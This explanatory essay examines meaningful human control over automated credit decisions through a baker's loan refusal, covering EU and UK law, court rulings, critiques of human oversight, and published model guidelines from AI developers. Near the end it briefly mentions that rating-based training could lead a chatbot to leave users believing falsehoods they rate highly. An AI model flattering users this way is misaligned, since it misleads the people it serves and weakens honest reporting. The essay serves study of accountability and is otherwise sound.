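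Tracking means that the whole process, people and software together, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the outcome would have changed accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the truth been different.

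A system can give correct answers without tracking what matters. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolves stood in snow, and the program did well by detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Nobody meets the condition, because no one person understands both. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) describes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral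 agent is responsible.

The responsible person does not have to be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, someone can be responsible for an automated decision because of how she set up the system months earlier.

### The clerk's signature

Suppose the bank's policy is to lend to people who are likely to repay. The baker has paid every bill on time for six years, but she moved twice last year because her landlords sold the properties. The software treats frequent moves as a sign of financial trouble. It has no data on why people move, and the clerk has no time to ask. The bank would therefore give the same answer to the baker and to a tenant who moved to escape unpaid rent, which means the process does not track the reason that the bank's own policy gives for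 treating them differently.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a system respond well enough for its purpose, so one bad refusal doesn't show that the system fails their condition. They don't specify how well is enough, but a bank's system that wrongly refused one applicant in a thousand might pass.

The system also fails the tracing condition. The clerk knows that people may blame him, but he does not know what the score can and cannot measure. The agency's statisticians do know, but they regard lending as the bank's decision. If the bank's head of credit risk studied where the score goes wrong and took responsibility for the cut-off of 50, the system could meet the condition even if no clerk looked at the baker's application.

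| What control requires | What is missing in the baker's case | What an explanation could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome responds to relevant facts and reasons | Nobody takes account of why she moved | It could reveal that the moves lowered her score, but somebody would have to act on this |
| Someone understands the system's abilities and effects | The clerk knows only the score | It could help, along with test results and training |
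| That person accepts responsibility for the effects | The agency and the bank each leave it to the other | Almost nothing, because this depends on how the bank assigns duties |

An explanation could therefore help the clerk notice the problem, but he would also need time to look into it and the authority to approve the loan.

Control does not guarantee fair treatment either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. If the bank's directors wanted to avoid lending in poor districts, they could build software that did so reliably, understand it fully and take responsibility for it. Whether this counts as tracking depends on whose reasons are relevant, and the account allows disagreement about that.

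### What people are owed

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Algorithms and Autonomy* that respecting the autonomy of the people a system affects means using only systems that those people could reasonably endorse. Their main example is a school district in Houston that rated teachers with a private company's statistical model. Teachers could lose their jobs over the ratings but could not check them, because the company kept its method secret. To judge a system, Rubel and colleagues ask how reliable it is, how much is at stake, whether it holds people responsible for things beyond their control and whether it burdens some groups more than others.

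They also argue that people have a claim to information about such systems, on two grounds. The first is practical agency, the ability to act on one's situation. They discuss Catherine Taylor, who lost a job opportunity because a data company's report attributed another woman's criminal charges to her. She needed to know about the report to get it corrected. The second is cognitive agency, the ability to understand and assess one's situation, which matters even to a person who can't change it.

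The second ground goes further than Vaassen's argument, which is about people's ability to plan. Even if the baker is retiring and has no more loans to plan for, on this view she can still ask why the bank considered her a bad risk. Rubel and colleagues allow other interests, such as stopping fraudsters from gaming a system, to outweigh her claim to an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would not satisfy that claim, because she would misunderstand her situation.

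### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some of these claims legal rights. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. There are exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with her explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

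In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice largely closed an apparent loophole in Article 22. The word "solely" seemed to let banks avoid the article by having a clerk sign every refusal. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the first in which the Court interpreted Article 22.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. On that view, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

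The CJEU (2023) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused consumers' loan applications when the score was too low. The agency that scored the baker would therefore probably owe her an explanation, even though a clerk signed the refusal.

The ruling does not define how much reliance counts as "strongly". Suppose 200 applicants score below 50 and the clerks refuse 196 of them. If the clerks had examined each applicant's accounts and would have refused 190 of them anyway, the score made little difference, even though the refusals suggest heavy reliance on it. As in the experiments on advice, agreement alone does not show how much people relied on the system. The bank could find out by having clerks assess a sample of applications without seeing the scores.

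### What the company must explain

In 2025, the Court addressed what explanations must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

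An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the agency should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned her for each factor. The expert also wanted it to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the customer could check whether the explanation was accurate.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) ruling, by contrast, entitles people to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. A company owes this explanation even if its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

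The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. If the agency that scored the baker blamed her income when the software had marked her down for moving house, it would break the rule however convincing she found the explanation. But she would have trouble detecting this. The Court did not adopt the expert's proposal that the customer receive a list of scores to compare with her own. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Checking whether an explanation is faithful may therefore depend on whether those bodies have the expertise and time.

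According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Counterfactuals only partly serve this purpose, since they are more useful for reapplying than for contesting a refusal. The baker can challenge the refusal if the agency has recorded a move that never happened. But if the record is correct, she needs someone to listen to her argument that the moves don't reflect her finances.

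### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble the tracing condition, and the way the bank has arranged the clerk's job would probably breach them.

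They do not apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* says the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards that companies can follow. The business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the standalone systems, so the baker's bank has until December 2027 to comply.

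Article 86, as amended, gives people a separate right to an explanation (European Commission, *Article 86*). It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, if they significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

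This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Before the Act's adoption, a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concluded that the right could still add something useful to the GDPR. It would probably help, for example, when a clerk considers the score but makes the decision himself, because Article 22 may not cover such cases. The duty also falls on the bank, which the baker has dealt with, whereas she may never have heard of the credit agency.

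The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article's wording may require less. A bank could say that it used a credit score and refused the loan because the score was below its cut-off. This would describe the AI's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but the baker would still not know why her score was low.

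It is also unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* do not mention Article 86, so it appears to be in force. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover until then, and a court may have to settle the point.

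### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from her data. A minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

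Neither the British Act nor the SCHUFA ruling lets a bank rely on a signature alone. The EU's court considered how much the lender's decision depended on the score, while the British test depends on what the person contributed. Both tests probably give the same result for the clerk who has four minutes and is given no reasons. They could differ if he studied the baker's accounts for an hour and then followed the score anyway. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

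The larger difference is in when companies may automate decisions. EU law prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. The British Act generally permits them if the company tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as a person's health or ethnicity. The baker could still contest the bank's refusal in Britain, but the bank would not first have to show that an exception allowed it to automate the decision.

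### Can overseers do what the rules expect?

All these rules assume that a competent person who looks at a case can correct a bad output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make unsafe algorithms seem safe to use.

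Green adds that oversight shifts the blame. When a system harms someone, its seller and the agency that bought it can say that an official made the final decision, even though that official may have had little chance of spotting the error. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret risk score when sentencing, partly because the judges kept their discretion and would receive written warnings about the score's limits.

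Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a related problem they call agency laundering, in which someone responsible for a decision uses a technology to obscure that responsibility. For example, a manager might say that the software chose whom to dismiss. Both problems could occur at the baker's bank. The directors could blame the software for the refusal and, if somebody showed that the software was at fault, blame the clerk for not correcting it.

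The experiments on reliance partly support Green's claim about people's abilities. But the factory workers and hurricane forecasters show that people can sometimes improve on a system when they have something to check it against, unlike the clerk, who has only the score.

A review by someone in that position may achieve little. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and the clerk reverses 20 of the wrong ones but also 18 of the right ones. The bank then makes 98 mistakes (80 unfair refusals and 18 bad loans) instead of 100. It could still report that a human had reviewed every case.

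Article 14 addresses this concern by mentioning automation bias, but a clerk who knows that people follow computers too readily still doesn't know which refusals to reverse. Governments still rely on oversight. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

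### Contesting, testing and limiting use

If the clerk cannot find the errors, the baker may be able to. She knows why she moved, and she has a strong interest in correcting the mistake. When she contests the refusal, she can bring a letter from her former landlord, which gives the reviewer evidence the software did not use. His task is easier than the clerk's because he has a specific claim to check. He still needs the authority to change the result, and if he treats the score as the safe option, the mistake will again go uncorrected.

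Letting people contest decisions cannot replace other checks. Many people won't complain because they lack the time or assume the computer is right, and those who most need a loan may be least able to wait for an answer. People whom the software wrongly approves have no reason to complain. Someone who sees only their own case also cannot detect patterns across cases, such as a system that marks down everyone who rents.

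Independent testing can reveal such patterns. Testers could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the number of moves, or lend to a sample of low scorers and see who repays. Green would require government agencies to provide evidence that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works. Applied to the bank, this would mean testing the clerks as well as the software. If the clerks reversed right and wrong refusals about equally often, the bank could not cite their review as a safeguard.

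Green also wants the public to review and approve these justifications before an agency adopts an algorithm, and wants some uses ruled out altogether. A public vote suits a welfare office better than a private bank, where a regulator would have to give the approval. In both cases, approval should come before adoption, because a system is much harder to withdraw once thousands of decisions depend on it.

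Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of social scoring, as well as predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban on crime prediction does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts about a crime. So even this ban relies partly on a human assessor, although it also requires evidence that exists independently of the system.

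Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account supports limits of this kind. They point out that if a self-driving car handles cyclists badly, engineers could keep control of it by giving it a separate lane. Similarly, a bank could use the score only for applicants with ordinary records, and send anyone who had recently moved, divorced or started a business to an officer who has an hour to spend on the case.

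### Rules that developers write for their models

Most of these rules usually don't cover someone who asks a chatbot whether to take out a loan, because she makes the decision herself. The answer she gets depends more on how the developer trained the model than on these rules, and two large developers have published how they want their models to behave.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, encourage independent thinking, and avoid fostering reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. For example, a user who only wants working code may not want to learn how to write it, but one who has said she wants to improve her skills should get help with that. The constitution also says that the models should express calibrated confidence and admit when they don't know something,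 and that their visible reasoning should reflect what drives their answers, which is the same standard of faithfulness discussed earlier.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, prohibits its models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by leaving out relevant facts. It tells them to express uncertainty when this could affect what a user does. It also ranks possible answers, from best to worst:

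1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

A model can follow this ranking only if it has some sense of when it is likely to be wrong.

These documents state the developers' aims but do not show how far the models achieve them. The study of Claude conversations found that users may give high ratings to conversations that leave them believing something false, so a developer that trained its models mainly on ratings could undermine its own rules. The rules also do not give users a court-enforceable right to demand an explanation, which the GDPR gives the baker.
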